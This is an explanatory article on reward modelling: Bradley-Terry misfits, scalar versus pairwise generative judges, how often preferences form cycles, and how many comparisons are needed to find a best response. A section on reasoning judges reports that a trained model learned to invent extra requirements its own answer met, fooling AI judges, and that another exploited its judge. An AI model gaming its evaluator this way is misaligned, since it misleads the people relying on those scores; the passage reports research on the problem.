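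Scores can get more pairs wrong when a cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. The average numbers of wins are 1.3 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.7 for B, so the fitted order is A, C, B, which gets only A over B right. The order A, B, C would get two pairs right, but training minimises the total penalty, and a single lopsided pair can account for most of that.

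### Misfits without a cycle

Preferences can have a perfectly consistent order and still break the rule that odds multiply. Suppose B and C are the same essay except that C gets an important date wrong, and A is an essay in a different style. Almost everyone who compares B with C prefers B. Opinion on A is nearly even whichever essay it faces, because style decides most people's choice. With the percentages from the opening example, the best Bradley-Terry fit looks like this:

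| Pair | Actual preference | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% |

The fitted rewards are 0.44 for B, 0 for A and −0.89 for C. The model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B and A to C. When judges compare all pairs equally often, the fitted order always follows the mean win rate, and B has the highest mean win rate because it beats C so often.

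Replacing the logistic function with another curve wouldn't help, because these preferences violate strong stochastic transitivity. Preferences must satisfy that condition whenever the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards and rises with it.

Even that strong condition doesn't guarantee a good fit. Suppose a judge picks the better of two responses 70% of the time, however far apart they are in quality. For three responses, the best fit predicts 64% for each pair adjacent in rank and 76% for the best against the worst. This fit ranks the responses correctly but gets the margins wrong, and reinforcement learning uses both.

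### What the training recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what Bradley-Terry training converges to when the model's assumption fails. They proved that the training penalty equals a constant plus the average gap between the true and predicted preferences, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average is over the comparisons in the dataset, so a pair that annotators compared ten times as often counts ten times as much.

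If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this weighting is harmless because, given enough labels, any mix of pairs that connects the responses leads to the same rewards. If they don't, the mix affects the rewards. In the essay example, B ranks first when annotators compare all three pairs equally often. If their preferences stay the same but they compare A with B more than four times as often as each of the other pairs, A ranks first.

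This complicates the case for choosing pairs carefully to save labels. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, a developer who concentrates on close or uncertain pairs reaches the same rewards with fewer labels, but with real preferences this choice may lead to different rewards, which more labels of the same kind won't correct.

Pukdee and colleagues also found that the Bradley-Terry model exactly fits datasets in which the winner and loser of each pair are drawn independently from two sources, such as a strong language model for every winner and a weak one for every loser. In that example, the learned reward for a response is the logarithm of the strong model's probability of writing it divided by the weak model's. Such a dataset can't contain a cycle, however people would have judged the pairs, so a good fit to it isn't evidence that human preferences follow the model.

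### How a pairwise judge works

A pairwise judge takes the prompt and both responses as one input. Zhang and colleagues describe two designs. One joins the three texts with separators and adds a small classifier that outputs the preference. The other gives a language model a written question about which of two summaries is better, and takes the preference from the model's score for one chosen token of its answer. Many newer judges are generative, meaning they write an assessment before naming a winner.

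Some errors are easier to catch when a judge sees both responses. If two essays give different dates for the same treaty, at least one must be wrong, and the judge can look into it. A model that reads only one essay has to already know the date or think to check it.

The judge's verdicts on different pairs can be inconsistent. A cycle in them may be real, or it may be a mistake. Position bias can even change the verdict on a single pair when the two responses swap places. Developers usually shuffle the order of the responses in the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that this reduces the problem but leaves the output highly asymmetric.

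Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tried a further remedy that had almost no effect. They trained judges with GRPO and doubled the reward for correct verdicts on a pair if the judge's majority verdict was right in both orders. The correct verdicts in any one group therefore all received 1 or all received 2, but GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so the advantages were the same in both cases. When they later used the judges to train language models, they collected verdicts on every pair in both orders and discarded pairs with contradictory verdicts.

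When a judge reads two responses together, one response can also lower the other's rating. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a pairwise judge to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which learned to invent extra requirements that its own response met. When GPT-4.1 judged the model's responses on a benchmark, it tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's instructions and so favoured those responses. A model that scores responses separately can also be fooled, but no response can lower another's score.

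### Scalar models against generative judges

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared the two kinds of model on seven benchmarks. The generative judges in the table read both responses and write out their reasoning. RM-NLHF, the paper's own method, also rewards a judge during training for making the same criticisms as human annotators.

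| Model | Average accuracy at 7–8 billion parameters | Average accuracy of the larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model of each size | 68.7% | 71.8% (70 billion) |
| RM-R1 (generative) | 57.6% | 70.4% (32 billion) |
| RRM (generative) | 59.0% | 70.1% (32 billion) |
| RM-NLHF (generative) | 63.4% | 73.0% (32 billion) |

The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the small RM-NLHF model, but the model's seven scores average 63.4%. The scalar model led the small models by either figure. The generative judges gained 10 to 13 points when scaled to 32 billion parameters, while the scalar models gained three points when scaled to 70 billion.

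The comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues is too limited to support their conclusion that scalar reward models benefit little from size. It includes only one scalar model above 8 billion parameters, and the two kinds of model had different base models and training data. One benchmark, RewardBench 2, also accounts for much of the scalar lead among small models. The best small scalar model beat RM-NLHF by 21.5 points on that benchmark, but by an average of only 2.5 points on the other six.

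Scalar models have since improved without getting larger. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (March 2026) lists results on RewardBench, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style. The 8-billion-parameter scalar model that led the small models in January averaged 76.0, and its successor of the same size averaged 83.2. A version with half as many parameters scored 81.4, ahead of older scalar models with 27 billion. Changes in base model and training apparently improved scalar models more than added size had.

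The remaining gap varies by task. On RewardBench, the newer 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.7, close to the 92.5% that Li and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra as a pairwise judge. On JudgeBench, where the judge must determine which response is correct, the smaller model scored 73.4 and Astra scored 93.1%. These figures come from different studies, and Astra is a far more capable model, so the 20-point gap can't be attributed to reading both responses.

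The *RRC* study comes closest to a controlled test. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative pairwise judge from the same 3-billion-parameter base model with the same preference labels. The generative judge ranked responses much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but its training data also included human-written explanations of the preferences, which the scalar model's did not. Its lead mostly disappeared when the researchers used its probabilities as training rewards.

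### The benefit of seeing both responses

Unlike a scalar model, a generative pairwise judge sees both responses and writes out its reasoning. Experiments that change only one of these factors give a better idea of what the extra calls add.

In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, models wrote out their reasoning and graded responses from 1 to 5, either one at a time or in pairs. Seeing both responses improved the accuracy of the preferences derived from the grades by up to 18%. Adding three graded examples to the prompt helped only slightly when models graded one response at a time.

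Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses. Counting a tie as half right, the model was 60.5% accurate when it scored each response from 0 to 100 and 80.6% accurate when it compared the two directly. Most of that difference came from ties. The model used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same one in 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparison left 3.9% tied. Among pairs without a tie, accuracy was 75.2% for separate scores and 81.1% for comparisons, a gap of about six points instead of 20. A scalar reward model rarely produces exact ties because its scores are finely graded, so the smaller gap is probably the better guide to how much accuracy it loses by scoring responses separately.

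A developer can also break ties by averaging several scores for each response. With five scores each, this takes 5K calls, which still grows in proportion to K and is fewer than comparing all pairs once K exceeds 11. In a trial by Landesberg with 500 prompts and four responses each, averaging five scores reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of these ties seem to have been broken almost at random.

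The advantage of comparing didn't extend to comparing every pair. Landesberg had two judges choose the best of four responses and measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each method achieved. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% with four separate scores and 12.3% with all six comparisons. GPT-5 achieved 79.8% and 68.6%, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. The samples were small, with 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. GPT-5's separate scores had achieved only 21% on the main set of 5,000 prompts, so the results from 40 prompts may not be typical.

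Other results are mixed. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports that small judges performed close to chance when they assessed one piece of reasoning at a time, but stayed reliable when they compared pairs. In *J1* (2025), a judge that scored responses separately beat its pairwise counterpart when a verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both orders of the responses. The separate scorer has an advantage on that test because its scores can't depend on the order.

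*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall between scoring responses separately and comparing them, partly because many models gave every response the same score. Models that did vary their scores could do better without comparing. On coherence, for example, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement with the reference labels was 0.353 when it scored responses separately and 0.245 when it compared them, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

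These experiments suggest that comparing helps most when a judge's separate scores are coarse or unreliable. Training on pairs may provide some of the same benefit without extra calls at the time of use. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) added pairwise examples to the training of a judge that scores each response alone, and the judge's score rose by 2.5 points to 90.4. Scalar reward models already learn from pairs in this way.

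### The benefit of written reasoning

Liu and colleagues measured how much reasoning helped an 8-billion-parameter judge that always saw both responses. With a much larger model's verdicts as the reference, reasoning raised the judge's accuracy from 79.8% to 85.0% before fine-tuning and from 90.0% to 94.8% after. That gain of about five points is close to the six that comparing added in Landesberg's untied pairs, but reasoning doesn't require a call for every pair, because a judge can also reason about one response at a time. Liu and colleagues also found that training a language model took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with one that scored responses separately.

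A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the judge's written reasoning is sound. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators and found that even strong models often gave a correct verdict with a flawed critique. Their small judge became more accurate on all seven benchmarks when they rewarded it for agreeing with human critiques as well as for correct verdicts.

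More accurate judges don't necessarily train better models. Raychev and colleagues tested this on creative writing, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read both stories in each pair. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered immediately trained models with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate experiment, a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better model than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

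Liu and colleagues found the opposite with pairwise judges. The model trained by a reasoning judge scored highly with the larger reference model, while the one trained by a non-reasoning judge learned to exploit its judge. But the high scores came largely from the kind of trickery that also fooled GPT-4.1. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the reference judge answered without reasoning, which may have favoured models trained by judges that also didn't reason, and the two kinds of judge were trained differently. When a different AI judge compared the best outputs from two of the settings, it preferred those from training with a non-reasoning judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show which setting is better.

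## How often do preferences run in cycles?

In published tests, AI judges have produced cycles in about 4 to 23% of trios of responses. No published rate seems to exist for people comparing language-model responses, and psychologists still disagree about how often people's choices between gambles form cycles. The rates are hard to interpret because random mistakes and majority votes can both produce cycles even when every judge has a consistent ranking.

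### Three ways to get a cycle

A single judge can have cyclic preferences by weighing different qualities in different pairs. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than a threshold, the employer picks the more intelligent one. Otherwise, the employer picks the more experienced one. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the applicants have these scores:

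| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

A and B differ by only one point in intelligence, so A wins on experience, and B beats C for the same reason. But C leads A by two points in intelligence, so C beats A. A judge who looks at clarity only when two responses are about equally accurate could produce the same cycle.

Majority preferences can be cyclic even if every voter has a consistent order, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the whole population is split into thirds this way, asking more people won't remove the cycle.

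One person can produce the same pattern over time. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe an academic who always meets a student at whichever available place is closest to that day's class. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so her ranking of meeting places A, B and C changes with the day. Over a term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, although her ranking is consistent on any given day.

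The third source of cycles is noise. Two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles, so a judge who chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of trios. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* used the same baseline, testing whether female fish chose consistently among three males more than the 75% of the time expected by chance.

Better judges produce fewer cycles by accident, but they still produce some. If a judge has a consistent order and picks the better response in each pair with probability p, the probability of a cycle is p²(1 − p) in one direction plus p(1 − p)² in the other, for a total of p(1 − p). That is 9% for a judge who is right 90% of the time. Sixteen responses contain 560 trios, so this judge would produce about 50 cycles without having any cyclic preferences.

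### Telling real cycles from noise

Repeating each comparison tests whether a cycle arose by chance. Suppose a judge makes each comparison 20 times and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A 14 times each. If A and B were evenly matched, there would still be a 5.8% chance that A would win at least 14 times, and the same is true of the other pairs. The evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest pair, so three such results don't make the cycle much more certain. A consistent judge could have clear preferences in two of the pairs and none in the third.

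With 60 comparisons per pair and 42 wins in each, the majority is still 70%, but an evenly matched pair would produce it only 0.13% of the time. That is convincing for one trio chosen in advance. A search through all 560 trios needs a stricter standard, because some will look like cycles by chance.

Half the repeats of each comparison should show the responses in the opposite order. A judge that always picks the first response would produce a cycle if it saw A before B, B before C, and C before A. With both orders, each response wins half the time against each of the others, so the cycle disappears.

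Some AI judges make the same mistakes when asked the same question again, so developers can also vary the wording of the request or test the judge on questions with known answers.

A further test shows whether a mixture of consistent orders could explain the results. Any one order contains at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C, and C over A, so in any mixture of orders the probabilities of all three add up to at most 2. Condorcet's voters reach this limit, with two thirds for each pair. The probabilities in the 70% cycle from the opening section add up to 2.1, so at least a tenth of the judges would need to have cyclic preferences themselves.

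Regenwetter and colleagues call this limit the triangle inequality, but it differs from the stochastic triangle inequality used for ranking. Choices can violate it even when the majorities contain no cycle. If judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, a mixture of consistent orders must put A above C at least 80% of the time, so a result of 70% would rule out such a mixture.

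To tell noise from lasting disagreement, a developer also needs to know who gave each label. If annotators split evenly on a pair, they may all be guessing, or half may firmly prefer each response. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that single anonymous labels can't distinguish these cases. Asking each annotator twice can distinguish them, because guessers will contradict themselves half the time and people with firm preferences won't. Annotators may also choose only because they have to, which a developer can find out by letting them decline.

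### People choosing between gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to provoke cycles. They ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, in steps of 25 cents and 1/24 in probability. Participants saw the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, which differed slightly in size between neighbouring gambles. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbours by payoff and between distant gambles by probability.

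Eighteen students took a screening test, and the eight who showed this pattern then judged all ten pairs 20 times each over five weekly sessions. One student chose the higher payoff in 75 to 85% of comparisons between neighbours, but in only 15% of comparisons between the two extremes. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by three scores. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and adjusted the applicants' scores to suit the students' thresholds. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of trios, more than the 25% expected from coin flips. Tversky selected both the people and the options, so these experiments show that some people have cyclic preferences in some situations, but they don't measure how common cycles are.

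Later analyses cast doubt on even the first result. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's significance test and found only one significant violation among the eight students. Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether each student could have been switching between consistent orders, and clearly ruled this out for only one of the eight. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of answers, two were significantly inconsistent with such switching, both from the same student. A test with a 5% false-positive rate could produce two or three such violations by chance.

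Counting cycles would have been a misleading way to tell which sets of answers violated the mixture model. Each set contained 200 trios, counting repeats. The two sets that violated the model had 29 and 46 cycles, while the other 52 sets had between 0 and 55.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) finds more evidence of real cycles. It summarises Bayesian analyses of four replications, which found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over a fifth of participants, and against mixtures of consistent orders for about a quarter. The threshold for "strong" was low: the data had to be only about three or more times as likely under a model with no such restriction. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which a cycle can be the most common pattern of choices.

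Most of these studies used options chosen to provoke cycles, so cycles are probably less common in ordinary comparisons of responses. Model responses do involve similar trade-offs, though, such as between accuracy and clarity.

### Measured rates for AI judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had AI judges compare three language models' responses to the same instructions. They had each pair judged in both orders, averaged the results, and repeated this for four different trios of models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured cycles in judgements of long answers to questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested a small judge on two public preference datasets.

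| Judge | Cycle rate | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Coin flips | 25% | – |

The studies used different responses and ways of counting, so small differences between judges mean little. All these judges are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

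GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate is close to that of coin flips, and position bias affected at least one of its three comparisons for over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when the three models were similar in quality, as they would be if noise caused them. A judge with a consistent ranking that got 4 to 9% of pairs wrong would produce the same rates. But Xu and colleagues found some GPT-4-Turbo cycles in which every verdict stayed the same after they swapped the order of the responses, so position bias can't explain every cycle.

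Judging each pair in both orders, instead of in one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity by 17 to 44%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but produced more cycles. Allowing ties also produced more cycles.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 language models, which form 1,140 trios. Averaging over prompts therefore works well for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a developer who has to rank several responses to one prompt.

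More capable models seem to have fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle on a set of Quora questions. Among the 14 models without strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation for these 14 weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Several consistent orders in one model

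A language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree, so it might switch between consistent rankings, as the academic with three classrooms does. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models judged all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, with each pair shown in both orders and with four wordings.

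Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single set of scores plus independent noise could explain the choices. Any such explanation implies strong stochastic transitivity, so they measured how far the choices violated that condition and simulated how large the violations would be by chance. The real violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task, and remained when they looked at one wording and one order at a time.

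This result is stronger evidence against a single score than for cycles, because preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity and still have a consistent order, as in the previous section's essay example. But some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

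Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model with up to five orders. For each comparison, the model draws one order at random, with some orders more likely than others, and then generates a choice with Bradley-Terry noise and an occasional coin flip. To test it, they hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single order. It helped most with the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and city populations.

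The number of orders ranged from one to almost five and varied by task, even within a model. Gemma 4 31B had one order for the moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. The high counts are less certain because, in simulations, the method recovered up to four orders well but was less reliable with five. Chawla and colleagues also note that errors shared between comparisons could look like multiple orders.

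Some of these orders reflect factual mistakes rather than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest city in two of its orders, which together accounted for 41% of its choices, and as the 41st in its main order. Denver is 19th. A richer preference model could predict this judge's answers better by reproducing its errors about Denver, but that would not help a developer who wanted correct answers.

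The same method found three orders in human answers to the moral dilemmas. The most common, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected law-abiding and high-status people instead. If these were three groups with firm preferences, the largest would have a majority and win every vote, so a cycle like Condorcet's could not occur.

### Majority cycles among many responses

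Majority cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) starts with three responses, which people can rank in six ways. If the share of people holding each ranking is random, about 6% of the possible populations have a majority cycle.

If at least three annotators each rank K responses independently, with all K! rankings equally likely, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂K), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This probability therefore approaches one exponentially fast as K grows. With three annotators, any given trio of responses has a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle. At K = 16, an average of 31 of the 560 trios form cycles.

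They proved a similar result for when some responses are better than others. The result assumes that the annotators' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the responses' strengths stay between fixed limits as K grows. Its constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

These cycles come largely from the small number of annotators. Plackett-Luce rankings imply Bradley-Terry preferences in the population, which contain no cycles. If the strengths all differ and K stays fixed, the majority cycles disappear as more annotators are added. If all rankings are equally likely, every pair is evenly matched in the population, so a panel's majorities depend on who happened to be asked. Counting only pairs with clear margins would exclude most of these cycles.

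Real annotators also agree more than these assumptions imply. For instance, they agree that a response full of errors is bad. But groups of annotators with opposing values could produce lasting cycles, as in Condorcet's example, and neither assumption covers this case.

There can be a clear best response even when some preferences form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them. Under their assumptions, though, a response that beats all others, called a Condorcet winner, becomes rarer as the number of responses, K, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly with 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves it.

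### Information or error?

Some developers treat cycles as errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a labelling process that corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. The resulting labels agreed with a human reference 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. The process also added AI labels and other checks, so the results don't show how much handling cycles this way helped. *ELSPR* (2025) describes a method for reducing cyclic preferences in the data used to train AI judges.

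This approach makes most sense when a question has a correct answer. If one city is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, the third can't be larger than the first. Cycles are also linked to position bias and weaker models, which suggests that many of the AI judges' cycles are mistakes. But a reward model that can't represent cycles is a poor test of whether they are real, because it will contradict at least one label in every cycle, whether or not the cycle is a mistake.

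*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead models preferences as having both a transitive part and a cyclic part. This is more appealing for questions of taste or values, where a cycle may come from groups of people who want different things. A single score would hide that disagreement, and changing the labels to remove cycles would erase the evidence of it. Datasets built to contain cycles can be used to test whether a model can represent them, but not to estimate how often they occur in practice.

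The measured rates suggest that cycles usually reduce accuracy less than ordinary mistakes do. With three responses per prompt, the best possible order gets one pair wrong in each cycle, so a cycle rate of 8.5% means that a scalar model must contradict at least 2.8% of the judge's verdicts. The best scalar model in the previous section, tested on different data, got about 17% of its answers wrong. The unavoidable error can be larger with more responses, and it matters only if the cycles are real.

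A developer can measure how often an AI judge's preferences run in cycles. Comparing three responses to each of 200 prompts, with every pair in both orders, takes 1,200 calls, or about $15 at the GPT-6 Astra price used earlier. If few cycles appear in both orders, there is little for a richer preference model to capture.

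## How many comparisons are needed once cycles are allowed?

With 16 responses, 26 comparisons are enough to find a response that beats all the others, or to show that there isn't one, even if preferences contain cycles. Finding every response with the most wins can take all 120 possible comparisons. With K responses, most other goals take on the order of K log K comparisons for an approximate answer and K² for an exact one.

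| Goal | Comparisons in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Condorcet winner, or proof that none exists | 2K − ⌊log₂ K⌋ − 2 |
| All responses with the most wins | K(K−1)/2 |
| Mean win rates to within ε | order K log K / ε² |
| Ranking within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible | order K log⁵ K / ε⁶ |
| Von Neumann winner to within ε | order K log K / ε² |
| Exact von Neumann winner | order K² |

The symbol ⌊log₂ K⌋ means log₂ K rounded down. The exact results assume that comparing a pair once reveals its winner, which suits an AI judge that always gives the same verdict on a given pair. If the winner is whichever response most people prefer, each comparison takes many human labels.

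### A response that beats all the others

A Condorcet winner would win any knockout, because it never loses. The method in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) therefore runs a knockout and then compares the winner with every response it hasn't yet faced. If the knockout winner loses any of these comparisons, there is no Condorcet winner.

With 16 responses, the knockout takes 15 comparisons. Its winner has met four opponents and must still be compared with the other 11, for a total of 26. If preferences had a consistent order, the first 15 would be enough, so checking for cycles adds 11. No method can guarantee a smaller total. Dey (2018), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, credits this result to a 1997 paper by Balasubramanian, Raman and Srinivasaragavan. Procaccia rediscovered the result in 2008.

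When verdicts are noisy, it takes many comparisons to tell which of two closely matched responses is better. If a method compares the winner with each of the others until every result is clear, the number of comparisons grows with the sum of the inverse squares of the winner's margins. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, found a method that needs fewer comparisons when the winner is nearly tied with some of the others, because it can instead show that each of the other responses clearly loses to some response.

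Suppose the best of 16 responses beats each of the others only 51% of the time. The other 15 are arranged in a circle, and each beats the next seven 80% of the time and loses to the remaining seven 80% of the time. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, testing directly whether the best response beats each of the others takes on the order of 15/0.01² = 150,000 comparisons, while finding a clear defeat for each of the others takes on the order of 380. The cycles make the winner easier to find because they give every other response a clear defeat. This works only if a Condorcet winner is known to exist. Otherwise, the developer still has to check that the best response's 51% win rates aren't really 49%.

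### The responses with the most wins

When there is no Condorcet winner, an alternative is to choose the responses with the most wins, known as the Copeland set. Dey proved that finding this set can require comparing every pair.

Five responses can form a circle in which each beats the next two. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E and A, and E beats A and B. Every response has two wins, so all five belong in the answer.

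Now suppose a method has made nine of the ten comparisons and skipped A against B. Its answer either includes A or leaves it out:

- If the answer includes A, it is wrong if B beats A, because B then has three wins and A has one.
- If the answer leaves A out, it is wrong if A beats B, because all five responses then have two wins.

The method can't rule out either possibility from the nine known results. The same argument applies to each of the ten pairs, since reversing any single result leaves one response with three wins and another with one. It also applies to a circle of any odd size, so with 15 responses, each beating the next seven, a method needs all 105 comparisons.

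Naming just one response with the most wins is slightly easier. A method that skipped A against B could still name B, which is at least tied for the most wins whichever way that comparison goes. But the number of comparisons still grows with K² in the worst case. *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Arora and Kumar, 2026) lists this bound among the known results for ordinary computers. The bound also applies to methods that choose pairs at random and occasionally give a wrong answer.

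A much weaker goal is to find a "king", a response that beats every other either directly or through one intermediate, as when A beats B and B beats C. One can find a king by picking a response at random, keeping only those that beat it, and repeating until none are left. The last response picked is a king, and the search takes fewer than 2K comparisons on average. However, being a king may be only weak evidence of quality, since every response in the circle of five is a king.

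### When the best response rarely loses

The circle is the worst case because its top responses lose half their comparisons. *An Optimal Algorithm for Finding Champions in Tournament Graphs* (Beretta, Nardini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the number of comparisons needed to find a champion, a response with the most wins, is proportional to K times the number of comparisons the champion loses.

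Let ℓ be the champion's number of losses. Proving that the champion has the most wins requires finding at least ℓ losses for each of the other K − 1 responses, because any response with fewer known losses might still have more wins. Each comparison produces only one loss, so the proof takes at least ℓ(K − 1) comparisons. That is 8 of the 10 possible comparisons in the circle of five, and 98 of the 105 in the circle of 15. If the best of 16 responses loses only once, the minimum is 15.

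The method of Beretta and colleagues comes within a constant factor of this minimum without knowing ℓ in advance:

1. Assume that the champion has fewer than α losses, starting with α = 1.
2. Compare the remaining responses with one another and drop each one when it reaches α losses. Stop when 2α remain.
3. Compare these with all K responses. If the best of them has fewer than α losses, it is the champion.
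4. Otherwise, double α and start again, reusing the earlier verdicts.

Step 2 can always continue until 2α responses remain. If 2α + 1 responses are all compared with one another, they average α losses each, so at least one reaches the limit. Each round takes at most 3αK comparisons. This guarantee is too loose for small groups. With 16 responses and one loss, it allows up to 144 comparisons, but there are only 120 pairs, so the method never needs more than 120 if it reuses verdicts.

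Beretta and colleagues tested the method on 6,980 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries. For each question, a model called duoBERT compared 30 text passages in pairs to find the best answer, judging every pair in both orders. Comparing all pairs took 870 model runs and 57.3 seconds per question. The new method took 65 runs and 4.3 seconds, and was just as accurate. Even when one passage wins every comparison, any method needs at least 58 runs. The new method used an earlier model's ranking of the passages, and without that ranking it needed 77 runs.

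These savings depended on the judge's preferences having very few cycles near the top. The champion lost an average of 0.05 comparisons, so about 95% or more of the questions had a Condorcet winner. The second-best passage lost 1.09 comparisons on average and the tenth-best lost 9.19, close to the 1 and 9 that a perfectly consistent order would give. More cycles would require more runs. Finding more winners also takes more runs, even with a consistent judge. Finding the top ten took 711 runs, because the tenth-best passage loses to the nine above it.

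Counting probabilities instead of wins also increased the number of runs needed to find the champion, to 134. A passage that duoBERT preferred with a probability of 0.9 then counted as losing a tenth of a comparison, and the champion's expected losses rose to 0.78.

### When only a few responses are in contention

Cycles among weak responses don't affect which response is best. The top cycle is the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle. The responses with the most wins always belong to the top cycle, so a method that finds the top cycle can ignore all other responses.

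Dey showed that if the top cycle has at most k members, and k is known in advance, a method can find the cycle with on the order of kK log K comparisons. Members lose only to other members, so each loses at most k − 1 times. But in any group of 2k responses, the average number of losses within the group is k − ½, so at least one response loses k or more times. That response can't be in the top cycle, so the method can discard it.

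A simple version of this idea keeps a pool of 2k responses, where k is the largest size the top cycle could have. It compares every pair in the pool, discards a response with at least k losses, adds a new one, and repeats. For 16 responses and a top cycle of at most three, the first six responses take 15 comparisons and each of the ten added later takes five, for a total of 65. The total rises to 99 if the top cycle could have five members, and to all 120 possible pairs if it could have eight.

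The top cycle of a large group may not be small. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) shows that the top cycle of a large random set of results almost always includes every response, unless the probability of an upset shrinks about as fast as 1/K. Judge errors alone can produce a large top cycle. If a judge has a consistent order but gets 10% of pairs wrong, the best of 16 responses wins all its comparisons only 21% of the time.

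### Mean win rates from random opponents

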